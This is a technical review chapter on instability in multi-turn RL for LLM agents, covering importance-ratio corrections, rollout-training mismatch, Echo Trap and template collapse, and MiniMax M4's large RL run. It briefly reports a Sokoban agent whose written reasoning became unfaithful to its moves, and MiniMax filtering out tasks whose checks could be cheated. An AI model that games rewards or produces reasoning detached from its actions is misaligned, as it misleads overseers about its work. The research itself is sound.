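The obvious repair for extreme software errors is a cap. Yao, Liu and colleagues multiply each token's update by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(a)},\,C\right)$$

where both probabilities come from the same weights, one from the training program and one from the generation program. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that this improved ordinary 16-bit training and let them generate text in a faster 8-bit format without losing performance. A fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model was unsure about, since a token with a probability of 0.9 can't have its probability rise by more than 11%. Yu and colleagues therefore use a cap that depends on the model's confidence, and got the best average on five math benchmarks with each of three mixture-of-experts models.

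Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives the whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s=\exp\!\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\rho_t\Big)$$

In the example, $s$ is 1.001 whatever the response's length. Clipping then keeps or drops the whole response, and a single odd token has little influence. But this stability comes from shrinking a factor of 22,000 to 1.001, so the method doesn't correct for the mismatch. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model completed 48.8% of WebShop purchases when trained with GSPO and 44.2% when trained with GRPO. On ALFWorld, GSPO did about two points worse than GRPO on familiar tasks and three points better on new ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GSPO did worse than GRPO on both benchmarks.

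MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, goes back to single tokens but never drops one for having a high ratio. The version that MiniMax describes for Forge maximizes an average over all tokens of

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where sg means that the algorithm treats the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The difference from PPO matters most for rare choices. Suppose the refund agent seldom notices that it has pulled up the wrong order, and an update raises the probability of the first word of that remark from 1% to 2%. The ratio is 2, so PPO stops reinforcing the word for the rest of that batch, even if it led to a success. CISPO continues to reinforce it with a capped weight. The cap limits noise, but the method still ignores the changed chance of reaching that point. MiniMax used CISPO to train M2.5 on contexts of up to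 200,000 tokens and reports that the run stayed stable, without showing how much of that stability came from CISPO.

CAPO, introduced earlier for its turn-level critic, also gives each complete action a single ratio. If $z_i$ is the logarithm of a token's ratio, $L$ the number of tokens in the action and $\hat\mu$ the average of $z$ over the batch, the ratio is

$$w=\exp\!\Big(\hat\mu+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(z_i-\hat\mu)\Big)$$

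Dividing by $\sqrt L$ is a compromise between using the exact product of the token ratios and using their geometric mean. As actions get longer, the product varies more and is clipped more often, while the geometric mean varies less and is clipped less often. If the token errors are independent, dividing by $\sqrt L$ keeps the spread about the same at every length. For an action of 100 tokens with $z_i=0.001$ in a batch where $\hat\mu=0.0005$, the product is 1.105, the geometric mean is 1.001 and CAPO's ratio is 1.0055.

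Wang, Li and colleagues compared these choices with the same 4-billion-parameter model and turn-level advantages.

| Ratio | ALFWorld success | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratio for each token | 84.3% | 73.8 |
| Exact product over the action | 74.3% | 68.7 |
| Geometric mean over the action | 89.3% | 75.1 |
| Square-root scaling without $\hat\mu$ | 90.7% | 76.2 |
| CAPO | 92.9% | 78.1 |

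The exact ratio did worst, which fits the argument that exact correction is too noisy. But the exact ratio's poor result may also depend on the clipping range. CAPO works best with a very small $\epsilon$ of 0.001, where almost any exact product would fall outside the range. With $\epsilon=0.1$, CAPO's ALFWorld success rate dropped to 83.6%, below that of the ordinary token ratio.

Another approach is to discard episodes on which the two policies differ too much. Li, Liu and colleagues drop a whole episode if the difference exceeds a limit at any one token, because a later token can't make up for an earlier mismatch. Longer episodes are therefore more likely to be dropped. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token answers are kept, but only 37% of 10,000-token episodes are, and each discarded episode may have taken several minutes to run. A milder rule drops an episode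 only when the geometric mean of its token probability ratios is too far from 1. According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who developed that rule at ByteDance, DeepSeek adopted it for its V3.2 model.

### Testing rounding errors on their own

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell whether rounding differences cause a collapse or merely accompany it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) distinguishes these cases with a generation program called VeXact. VeXact uses the same model code and arithmetic routines as the training software and always adds numbers in the same order, so its results match the training software's to the last bit.

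The main test compared two runs that differed only in their generation software, vLLM or VeXact. Both runs trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and made only one update per batch, so the weights were never out of date. With vLLM, the model's score on the AIME 2024 math competition rose to 0.293, then fell to 0.067 as training went wrong after step 280. With VeXact, the score kept rising and reached 0.534.

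GRPO didn't prevent the problem. A 1.7-billion-parameter model kept a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, when the trainer recalculated the old probabilities for the ratio itself, the ratio started at exactly 1 and hid the mismatch, and the reward eventually fell to almost zero. When the trainer used vLLM's probabilities instead, the reward fell to about 0.4. Even then, an update that raised a token's probability in the training software didn't always raise it in the generation software. The best remedy came close to matching VeXact by combining Yao, Liu and colleagues' cap with a rule for discarding answers whose total mismatch was too large.

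All of these runs trained on single answers to math problems, so rounding differences can cause a collapse even without tools or multiple turns. The average difference per token was small, but the worst tokens differed by a factor of nearly three.

Li, Zhou and Lan compared rounding errors with old weights. They split the mismatch for each token into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(a)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}}_{\text{older weights}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(a)}}_{\text{different software}}$$

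Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the generator's weights run in the training software. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. In one condition, the generator used 8-bit numbers with current weights. In the other, it used 16-bit numbers but kept its initial weights for the whole run, an extreme case. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles. The model solved 8.2% of them before training and 46.5% after training without either problem.

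| Correction | 8-bit generation | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

In on-policy training, the pushes towards all the possible next tokens average to zero, so an advantage that is the same for every token has no effect. When a different policy chose the tokens, the pushes no longer average to zero, and the update moves the model even if no option was better than another. *Score centering* removes this error by subtracting the average push.

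This was enough for 8-bit generation because the rounding error stayed about the same size throughout the run. The error from old weights grew about a hundredfold, because a biased update moves the model further from the generator, which makes the next update more biased. Capping the ratios slows this growth for a while. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11, and the capped ratios no longer kept training stable. Li, Zhou and Lan's method copies the new weights to the generator when this happens.

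PPO compares the current model with an older one, and the choice of older model, which is easy to overlook, also makes a large difference. In one of the paper's tests with old weights, PPO used the model from just before each batch, so every probability ratio between the two started at 1 and clipping couldn't account for how far the model had already moved from the generator. Accuracy fell to zero. The paper's method clips against the generator's weights instead, and reached 31.7%.

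*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the size of the software mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and that smaller updates can suppress it. It disputes the finding that the mismatch stays the same size, but both findings may be right, since an error that is steady over 40 steps could still grow over a thousand.

### Making the two sides agree

Developers can also reduce the mismatch instead of correcting for it. VeXact shows that exact agreement is possible, but fixing the order of the arithmetic gives up some speed. Using a more precise number format sacrifices less speed. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), Qi and colleagues found that BF16 rounding errors build up as a model generates text, and that using FP16 for both generation and training reduces the divergence substantially. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision, so it can represent 257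 exactly and BF16 cannot. FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers, however.

For mixture-of-experts models, the generation software can record which experts it used for each token, and the trainer can use the same ones. *FP8-RL* calls this method Rollout Routing Replay. It prevents a small rounding difference from sending the calculation through different parameters, but the rounding difference remains. Replay may also be less suitable when older weights generated the tokens, because the updated model might choose other experts for them.

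*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition, a company that develops coding agents, combined several of these remedies in its earlier, smaller runs. It used importance ratios, expert replay and *quantization-aware training*, in which the trainer imitates the rounding of the 4-bit numbers used for generation. The company describes the mismatch between training and generation as one of the most problematic issues in its asynchronous training.

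More precise arithmetic can't fix the mismatch caused by shortened histories, because the two sides process different text. The trainer can instead save the exact input for every turn and reuse it in the update. Li, Cao and colleagues do this in RTPO, and reusing the inputs may account for much of the gain described earlier. Saving each input separately produces many overlapping samples, which would take a lot of compute to train on without something like Forge's prefix merging.

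Matching the inputs doesn't teach the model to write good summaries. For that, MiniMax treats managing the history as an action within the episode. The sequence might go like this:

1. The agent has read 40 pages, and its context is nearly full.
2. It writes a summary of what it has found, and the software replaces the old pages with it.
3. The agent continues from the summary, and a grader scores the final answer.
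4. The update covers the summary as well as the searches, and uses the shortened history as the input for every later turn.

If the summary leaves out a fact the answer depends on, the episode fails and the summary receives part of the penalty. MiniMax says that earlier models did worse when developers shortened their histories only after training, because the models were not used to the sudden changes. It reports that shortening histories during training as well brought a noticeable improvement, but gives no figures. Pan and colleagues likewise trained SWE-1.7 to summarize its work and continue from the summary, so it can work on tasks longer than its context window.

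### What only interaction adds

Rounding errors, expert choices, compounding ratios and old weights also affect long single answers, although waiting for tools gives the weights more time to change. Edited histories and tokens that change between turns arise mainly in multi-turn training. Tool results may also make the other errors worse by taking the model into unfamiliar situations.

*Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) measured this last effect. Microsoft's engineers had seen long training runs become unstable while the average reward, loss, entropy and KL divergence looked normal. To reproduce the pattern, they trained an open model in a loop with tools. They tracked the 95th percentile of how far each token's log-ratio was from zero, separating tokens written after a tool result from those written with only text before them.

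In text-only contexts, the extreme values of the ratio stayed level or shrank during training. After tool results, they grew steadily while the averages still looked normal. The proposed explanation is that tool results lead to text to which the reference model assigns a very low probability. That probability is the ratio's denominator, so even a modest update can make the ratio large. Restricting what the tools could return stopped the growth.

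Microsoft describes the experiments as small and short, and emphasizes the pattern rather than its size. Tokens after a tool call tend to come later in an episode, so some of the difference could come from length alone. The test with restricted tools makes the content of the tool results a more likely cause, unless the restriction also made the results shorter. Developers can benefit from monitoring the tokens after tool calls separately, because an average over the whole batch can hide the difference until the run is hard to save.

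There is less evidence about how often mismatch causes multi-turn training to fail. Liu, Li and colleagues ran GRPO four times on a 14-billion-parameter model that used tools over several turns, and every run collapsed after a period of steady learning. Some of the runs used each batch for only one update, which makes old weights an unlikely cause, and none of the usual fixes helped. They concluded that the runs collapsed because of the gap between generation and training software. That inference is reasonable, and the VeXact results make it more plausible, but testing it directly would require repeating a multi-turn run with software that matches exactly.

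Mismatch also can't be the whole explanation. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) notes that GRPO often collapses on multi-turn tasks with tools, while PPO stays comparatively stable. Running generation and training in separate programs would create a mismatch under either algorithm, so the difference must come at least partly from how the algorithms use the episodes.

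## How training collapses

Training can also collapse even when the generation and training software agree exactly. If an update makes the model slightly more repetitive, the next batch of episodes will be more repetitive too, leaving the trainer fewer differences between attempts to learn from. After many such updates, a model that had been improving may write nearly the same thing for every task, or write text that no tool can parse.

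### The Echo Trap

In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues studied this process with small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They used four environments:

- Bandit offers two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The model chooses once, so this is a single-turn task.
- Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle, here with one box on a six-by-six grid.
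- Frozen Lake is a grid with holes to avoid. The ice is slippery, and two moves in three go sideways.
- WebShop is the simulated store.

The models had 0.5 billion parameters for the games and 3 billion for WebShop. Each batch contained eight tasks with 16 attempts at each.

In Bandit and Sokoban, the models improved at first and then collapsed with both PPO and GRPO. PPO collapsed later and reached higher scores, probably because its critic smoothed the updates. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable, perhaps because the agent slips at random, which makes it hard for a critic to predict whether it will reach the goal. Neither algorithm collapsed in WebShop.

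Before training, the Bandit model gave varied reasons for its choice. One answer associated dragons with patience and strength and phoenixes with speed and creativity, and another argued that Phoenix would probably give a higher reward. After 150 steps, the sample answers all repeated the same sentence about intending to pick Dragon and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*. When a phrase happens to appear in rewarded answers, the update makes it more likely, so it appears more often in the next batch.

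Some of this narrowing is reasonable. Dragon's average reward of 0.25 makes it the correct choice every time, and a model doesn't need a new argument for it each time. Bandit is also a single-turn task, so the paper's clearest example of the Echo Trap doesn't depend on interaction. Interaction can make the trap worse, because a repetitive model also visits fewer situations.

Wang and colleagues looked for early warning signs of collapse. The *reward spread* is the standard deviation of the rewards for attempts at the same task. The *gradient norm* measures the overall size of the change proposed in an update. The reward figures below come from the PPO runs.

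| Environment | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | From step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | From step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | From step 110 |

Once the gradient spikes began, the runs were unlikely to recover, because even a small change to the parameters could drastically alter the model's behavior. Entropy also helped distinguish healthy runs from failing ones. It declined steadily in healthy runs, such as GRPO on Frozen Lake, but rose quickly or fluctuated when GRPO failed in Bandit and Sokoban, so a sudden increase in variety can be as bad a sign as a loss of it.

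Reward spread gave the earliest warning of collapse, but a drop is hard to interpret because the spread also falls when a model masters a task and all its attempts succeed. On Frozen Lake, the spread dropped when performance was close to its best. In Sokoban, it fell at the same time as the reward, so it gave no warning.

### Training on tasks with mixed results

To counter this collapse, RAGEN updates the model only on the tasks whose attempts vary most in reward. This goes further than dropping tasks whose attempts all earn the same reward, because it also drops those whose attempts differ only slightly. With PPO on Frozen Lake, training on all tasks stayed stable for about 100 steps. Keeping the top 75% of tasks extended this to 140 steps, and keeping the top half prevented the collapse entirely. Filtering helped less with GRPO, and it also mattered less in WebShop, where attempts at the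 same task already had very different results.

The full stabilized method, StarPO-S, also removes the KL penalty and raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The higher limit lets the probability of a successful action rise further in one batch. When Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, each improved the best score and delayed collapse.

A model can train stably and still learn little. With StarPO-S, the small model solved about 20% of the Sokoban puzzles. The same model reached 74.6% by imitating 1,000 solutions that a search program had found. On Frozen Lake, where luck decides much of the outcome, StarPO-S scored 21.8% and imitation scored 23%.

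The Sokoban model also wrote less reasoning before it moved, going from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Training it without any written reasoning barely changed its score on ordinary puzzles, and raised its score from 18.8% to 26.2% on puzzles that used unfamiliar symbols for the walls and boxes. The reward depended almost entirely on the moves, so the model could write nonsense without losing reward when its moves happened to work. In one puzzle it solved, the model had planned to push the target, which a player can't do.

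### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

If the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, the reasoning can also lose its connection to the task. A refund agent might write ten differently worded plans for the broken kettle, all of which would suit a lost parcel equally well. Its entropy would look healthy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this failure *template collapse* and separate it from ordinary loss of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

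$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is everything the model has read before it starts reasoning, and $Z$ is the reasoning it writes. $H(Z)$ is the variety of its reasoning across all inputs. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ is how much the reasoning reveals about which input the model was answering. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the input stays the same, which is the entropy trainers usually monitor.

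Suppose there are four equally common complaints and the agent uses 16 plans equally often, so that $H(Z)$ is 4 bits. If each complaint has its own four plans, the reasoning carries 2 bits of information about the complaint, and the entropy within each complaint is also 2 bits. If the agent instead picks any of the 16 plans for any complaint, its choice no longer depends on what the customer said. The mutual information drops to zero, but the monitored quantity, the entropy within each complaint, doubles to 4 bits.

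Calculating mutual information exactly isn't practical for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every input in the batch, then count how often the input it came from makes it most probable. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignored the input would be matched to the right one about 1.6% of the time. The calculation uses the model being trained and needs no new episodes.

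In the main experiments, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy within each input stayed high. Across runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and filters, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The +0.39 correlation is moderate, and it is partly due to filtering, which raised both mutual information and success. Mutual information seems useful as an early warning, but it can't predict the result of a run with much confidence.

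#### Signal and noise in an update

The explanation in RAGEN-2 starts from the two parts of an update. One part comes from the rewards, and the other comes from *regularization*, meaning the KL penalty and a bonus that some trainers add for entropy. The size of the reward part for a task $x$ has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards across attempts at that task (the square of the reward spread), and $C$ is a constant. When all attempts earn nearly the same reward, this part almost disappears, but the regularization part still pulls the model towards its starting point or towards greater variety, regardless of whether the reasoning suits the task. Over many updates, this pull could erase the differences between the model's responses to different tasks.

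Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted tasks into six groups by reward variance and measured the reward and regularization parts of the gradient in each. The reward part grew steadily with reward variance, while the regularization part stayed flat. Even the lowest-variance group produced a substantial reward gradient, although its small reward differences were mostly chance. GRPO can make this worse because it divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of rewards for that task. If four attempts at a task score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed completely and half had succeeded.

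In a more direct test, the researchers trained four models on Sokoban. They ranked the tasks in every batch by reward variance and trained each model on a different quarter. The two models trained on the highest-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the puzzles. The other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%, and their reasoning depended less on the puzzle.

The experiment is good evidence that reward variance matters, but weaker evidence that regularization causes the damage, because the model also learns little from tasks with low variance. Changing the strength of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus mainly affected entropy and rarely restored the link between reasoning and input. If regularization were the main cause, weakening it should have helped more. Random reward differences may cause much of the damage by themselves.

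#### How well filtering works

For each batch, the filter in RAGEN-2 ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps tasks from the top of the list until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight tasks have variances of 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, it keeps the first two. In one Sokoban experiment it kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight, and it keeps fewer as the model learns to solve more tasks on every attempt. Each training step took 26–41% less time because the trainer updated on fewer episodes.

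Filtering raised the 3-billion-parameter model's best score, averaged over two games and two kinds of math problem, by 6.9 points with PPO, 3.7 with GRPO, and 2.9 and 0.8 with the GRPO variants DAPO and Dr. GRPO. In a separate Sokoban comparison, the unfiltered run's success rate fell below 1% at some point, while the filtered run's never did. Filters that chose tasks by entropy or length did not prevent this drop. The exact gains are uncertain, since the filtered model's best Sokoban score varied from about 24% to 38% across the paper's experiments.

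Filtering can also lower performance. On Frozen Lake with GRPO, it lowered the score by 3 points in one experiment and 5 in another. In the second, all the tasks had similar reward variance, so the filter was discarding useful data almost at random. Filtering also stopped helping when the researchers made at least 80% of the moves random, because rewards then differed between attempts mainly through luck, and high variance no longer identified tasks useful for training.

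### When the model breaks its tool calls

Models that use tools write control tokens to mark where a tool call begins and ends and where the turn ends. Software reads these tokens to decide what to run, so a model that misplaces them can accomplish nothing even if its plan is sensible.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied training collapse in two small models in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. They trained the models on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a test in which a model has to call several tools over a conversation. The reward depended on completing the whole interaction.

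With plain GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down gradually. At first it kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then stray tool markers appeared inside its replies. Eventually most outputs were just the marker that opens a tool call followed by the marker that ends the turn. In the kettle conversation, such an agent would start to look up the order, then end its turn without naming a tool or an order number.

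Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed model on ACEBench, which has different tools and its own format for calling them. In the format used in training, the model scored 0%, down from 31.6% before training. In ACEBench's format, it scored 24.75%, close to the original model's 26.0%. RL had made certain control tokens far too likely in the training format but hadn't removed the model's ability to choose a tool.

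The researchers then tried *interleaved* training, which alternates between RL and imitation. When every attempt at a question failed, they added the correct solution to the set of examples the model imitated. The share of RL increased over time. In another version, the model also learned from comments that a language model wrote on the attempts. The table gives average success rates on new BFCL-V3 questions.

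| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation | 16.75% | 20.0% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| Interleaved, correct solutions | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| Interleaved, solutions and comments | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Interleaving prevented the complete failure that plain GRPO caused in both models, but much of the gain over the original models came from imitation. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the better interleaved version scored only 3.25 points higher than imitation alone, and the other scored slightly lower. One round of imitation before RL did not keep that model from collapsing.

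The timing of the examples mattered. When Hao and colleagues put correct solutions directly into the groups that GRPO compares, the two models scored 1.5% and 0%. The trainer treated these solutions as if the model had written them, although they were badly off-policy, and the model moved away from its starting point much faster than in ordinary RL.

Interleaving also made the models dependent on one format. In ACEBench's unfamiliar format, the interleaved versions of the smaller model scored 8.75% and 12.0%, compared with 26.0% for the original model. Even in the familiar format, they did worse than the original on ACEBench's tools. A developer whose agent will always run in the same software might accept this, but it would be a serious drawback for a general model.

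It is unclear why RL favors these tokens. They appear in every turn, so a small change in the wrong direction affects the whole episode, but Hao and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Models of this size have also had limited training in tool use. A large model that has already written millions of valid calls might be less prone to the problem.

### Unproductive thinking and repeated turns

In *T2PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) blame collapse on wasted exploration. An agent may keep writing after it has effectively made its decision, or keep taking useless turns after it has gone wrong. The extra text adds noise to the training update.

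As the model writes, T2PO tracks a signal that combines entropy with another measure of the model's confidence. When the signal stops changing much, T2PO ends the reasoning and makes the model act. If a turn's average signal is almost the same as the previous turn's, T2PO discards the newer turn and generates it again.

Across three runs with different random seeds, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with T2PO completed 81.6% of WebShop purchases, compared with 73.8% for GiGPO, the method that compares steps from the same state. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points with T2PO and 3.0 with GiGPO. The T2PO agent also needed about a quarter fewer turns.

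The separate tests support the explanation less clearly. Regenerating turns without cutting off the reasoning gave 73.3%, and cutting off the reasoning without regenerating turns gave 63.7%, so neither part alone beat GiGPO. A fixed limit on reasoning length reached 79.2%, so a simple cap may provide most of the benefit.

### How unlikely tokens reduce entropy

A run can also fail because it stops improving. Pan and colleagues describe entropy collapse in strong models as a loss of exploration in which the reward levels off within a few hundred steps. They trace part of the collapse to very unlikely tokens, which is surprising because sampling such tokens should add variety.

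Suppose the refund agent has written "Please send me your" and can continue with "order", "receipt" or "kitchen". Their probabilities are 70%, 29% and 1%. The model calculates these from three scores called logits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If it happens to write "kitchen", the policy gradient changes the logits in proportion to

$$A\,\nabla\log p_3=A\,(-p_1,\;-p_2,\;p_1+p_2)$$

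The conversation becomes muddled and fails, so the advantage $A$ is negative. With $A=-1$, the logit for "kitchen" falls by 0.99, while the other two rise by 0.70 and 0.29, with the larger increase going to the word that was already the most likely. The table shows the effect of one such update, with a step much larger than a real trainer would use.

| Next word | Before | Change to the logit | After |
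|---|---|---|---|
| order | 70% | +0.70 | 78.3% |
| receipt | 29% | +0.29 | 21.5% |
| kitchen | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.77 bits. Making "kitchen" less likely is desirable, but "order" has also become more likely relative to "receipt", although the failed attempt gave no evidence about which of those is better. The model writes "kitchen" only once in a hundred attempts, so the average effect is a hundredth as large. But if rare tokens usually lead to failure, the effect stays in the same direction, and it can occur at thousands of places in a long episode.

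A rare token that leads to success makes the probabilities more even instead, so the argument depends on rare tokens doing worse than average. Pan and colleagues say rare tokens often belong to episodes that have already gone off track. GRPO adds to the problem by penalizing even the harmless rare tokens in a failed attempt.

Cognition's remedy is *top-p sampling*, in which the agent chooses only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a fixed total. With a total of 95%, the agent could write "order" or "receipt" but never "kitchen", so no update would penalize "kitchen" and boost "order" as a side effect. Pan and colleagues report that this significantly helped preserve entropy.

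Top-p sampling can keep the agent from learning to correct its mistakes. If the agent has only a 1% chance of beginning to say that it has pulled up the wrong order, top-p can rule that out, and RL can't reinforce a correction that the agent never makes. The trainer also has to use the probabilities restricted by top-p in its importance ratios.

Average entropy may miss the places where variety matters most. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) found that entropy collapse in single-turn math training came from premature overconfidence at a few critical decisions, while the rest of the text contributed little. They apply a KL penalty to only about 5% of tokens. In an agent, the critical tokens might be the ones that choose a tool or decide whether to keep searching, but the math experiments don't test that.

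### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, often on puzzles that take five turns. RAGEN-2 has the most useful comparison across model sizes. The table shows the best success rates with PPO, with and without filtering. The average gain also includes the two kinds of math problem.

| Parameters | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Average gain |
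|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 5.5 points |
| 1.5 billion | 17.0% → 23.2% | 36.5% → 38.1% | 4.1 points |
| 3 billion | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 6.9 points |
| 7 billion | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 4.1 points |

The average gain doesn't disappear with size, but at 7 billion parameters most of it came from math. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points on Sokoban, so tasks with little reward spread still limit somewhat larger models. These results are best scores, so they don't show whether larger models collapse later or less often. The original RAGEN experiments also went up to 7 billion parameters and compared success rates. Larger models did much better in Bandit and WebShop, where knowledge of language helps, but only slightly better on the grid tasks.

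A better starting model should help somewhat, because it succeeds more often and its attempts are more likely to have mixed results. Wang and colleagues explain the stable WebShop runs this way. But a good start doesn't prevent collapse, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Wang, Cui and colleagues saw training become unstable with existing methods on 4-billion-parameter models that had already learned from successful episodes, and the 14-billion-parameter model that Liu, Li and colleagues trained with tools collapsed in all four runs.

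Very large models probably make fewer formatting mistakes, but they may run into other failures, because a model that is already confident starts with less varied outputs and small biases can build up over long runs. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports RL on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Training added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, even though Kimi K3 had already been through extensive RL for coding. Multi-turn RL can therefore keep improving a model hundreds of times larger than any in the collapse experiments. We can't tell from this result how much top-p sampling contributed, since the recipe, which builds on the one for SWE-1.7, combines it with many other measures.

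## What large training runs show

The claim that multi-turn RL doesn't scale could mean that training breaks down on very large models, or that using more compute soon stops helping. Successful runs on models with trillions of parameters have disproved the first. The second is harder to test, because developers usually publish their finished models' scores but not how those scores rose with compute.

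### MiniMax M4

MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on December 3, 2026, and said it had spent the equivalent of 20% of the pretraining compute on RL. OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT was less than 2%. A review on the Chinese news site Huxiu, citing MiniMax's technical report, adds that RL was still bringing gains at 20% and that the company wants to raise the share to 50%.

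MiniMax split its RL compute, equal to 20% of the pretraining compute, among 28 specialist models and then merged them. With an even split, each specialist would have received about 0.7% of the pretraining compute, a smaller share than InstructGPT got. M4 is good evidence that a developer can use a lot of compute for RL by covering many kinds of task, but weaker evidence that a single run keeps improving with that much compute. The 20% covers all of MiniMax's RL, including any single-turn tasks.

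*中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the method in MiniMax's technical report. MiniMax started all its specialist models from the same model, which had already learned from demonstrations. Each specialist had its own tasks, environments and reward rules, so MiniMax could train them in parallel on different clusters, and rewards designed for one field didn't interfere with another.

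Every training task had a request, an environment and a program to check the result. An automated process built each task, had a separate solver attempt it and reviewed the outcome. It removed a task if its check was too lenient, rejected valid solutions or could be cheated. Some new tasks came from failures that MiniMax found in records of its agents at work. Laboratories had no such records in 2021 because hardly anyone was using agents yet.

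#### Merging the specialists

To merge the specialists, MiniMax used *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*:

1. The student, which will become the final model, attempts a task and produces its own episode.
2. The specialist for that field reads the episode and assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote.
3. The update makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave it a lower one.

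In the usual form of this method, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{specialist}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose the student is handling the broken kettle and generates a token that starts an order lookup. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.6 and the customer-service specialist gives it 0.9, the advantage is about +0.41. If the student later generates a token that starts a refund to the wrong card, and it gave that token 0.3 while the specialist gives it 0.1, the advantage is about −1.10. The student gets a separate signal for every token, whereas an outcome reward gives it one score for the whole conversation.

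The student also trains in situations that its own earlier actions created, which ordinary imitation doesn't offer. The specialists don't have to run the environments again, since they only process the student's transcripts. But the method can pass on only skills the specialists already have, and they had to learn those through RL.

Distilling full episodes takes a lot of compute, so MiniMax began with the opening part of each episode and lengthened it in stages. In tests on three benchmarks of programming and business tasks, the student matched or slightly exceeded the specialists after about 40% of the GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) that training on full episodes took. This figure compares two ways of merging and excludes the compute used to train the specialists.

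#### Very small numbers and long episodes

MiniMax also used 4-bit numbers in RL to save memory and computation. With so few possible values, rounding can erase a small update. Suppose the nearest values that the format can store are 1.0 and 1.5, and an update raises a parameter from 1.0 to 1.01. Ordinary rounding turns it back into 1.0, so the parameter doesn't change in the model that generates episodes.

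One of MiniMax's remedies is *stochastic rounding*, which in this example would choose 1.5 with a probability of 2% and 1.0 otherwise. Any single parameter may be wrong, but the average change over many parameters is right. The problem is unrelated to the number of turns, but solving it reduces the computing resources needed to generate each long episode.

In multi-turn training, a model penalized only for the length of its reasoning may write less in each turn and compensate with more tool calls and corrections. MiniMax therefore penalized both long reasoning and extra turns. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, this cut total output by about 20%, reduced the number of turns and improved the results.

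These comparisons test the merging schedule and the length penalty. Measuring the contribution of RL as a whole would require comparing MiniMax's M4 with the model it started from. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave M4 a score of 47 on its Intelligence Index, which the Huxiu review says tied it with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best Chinese open model. That score can't replace the comparison because it reflects M4's size, pretraining data and demonstrations as well as its RL.

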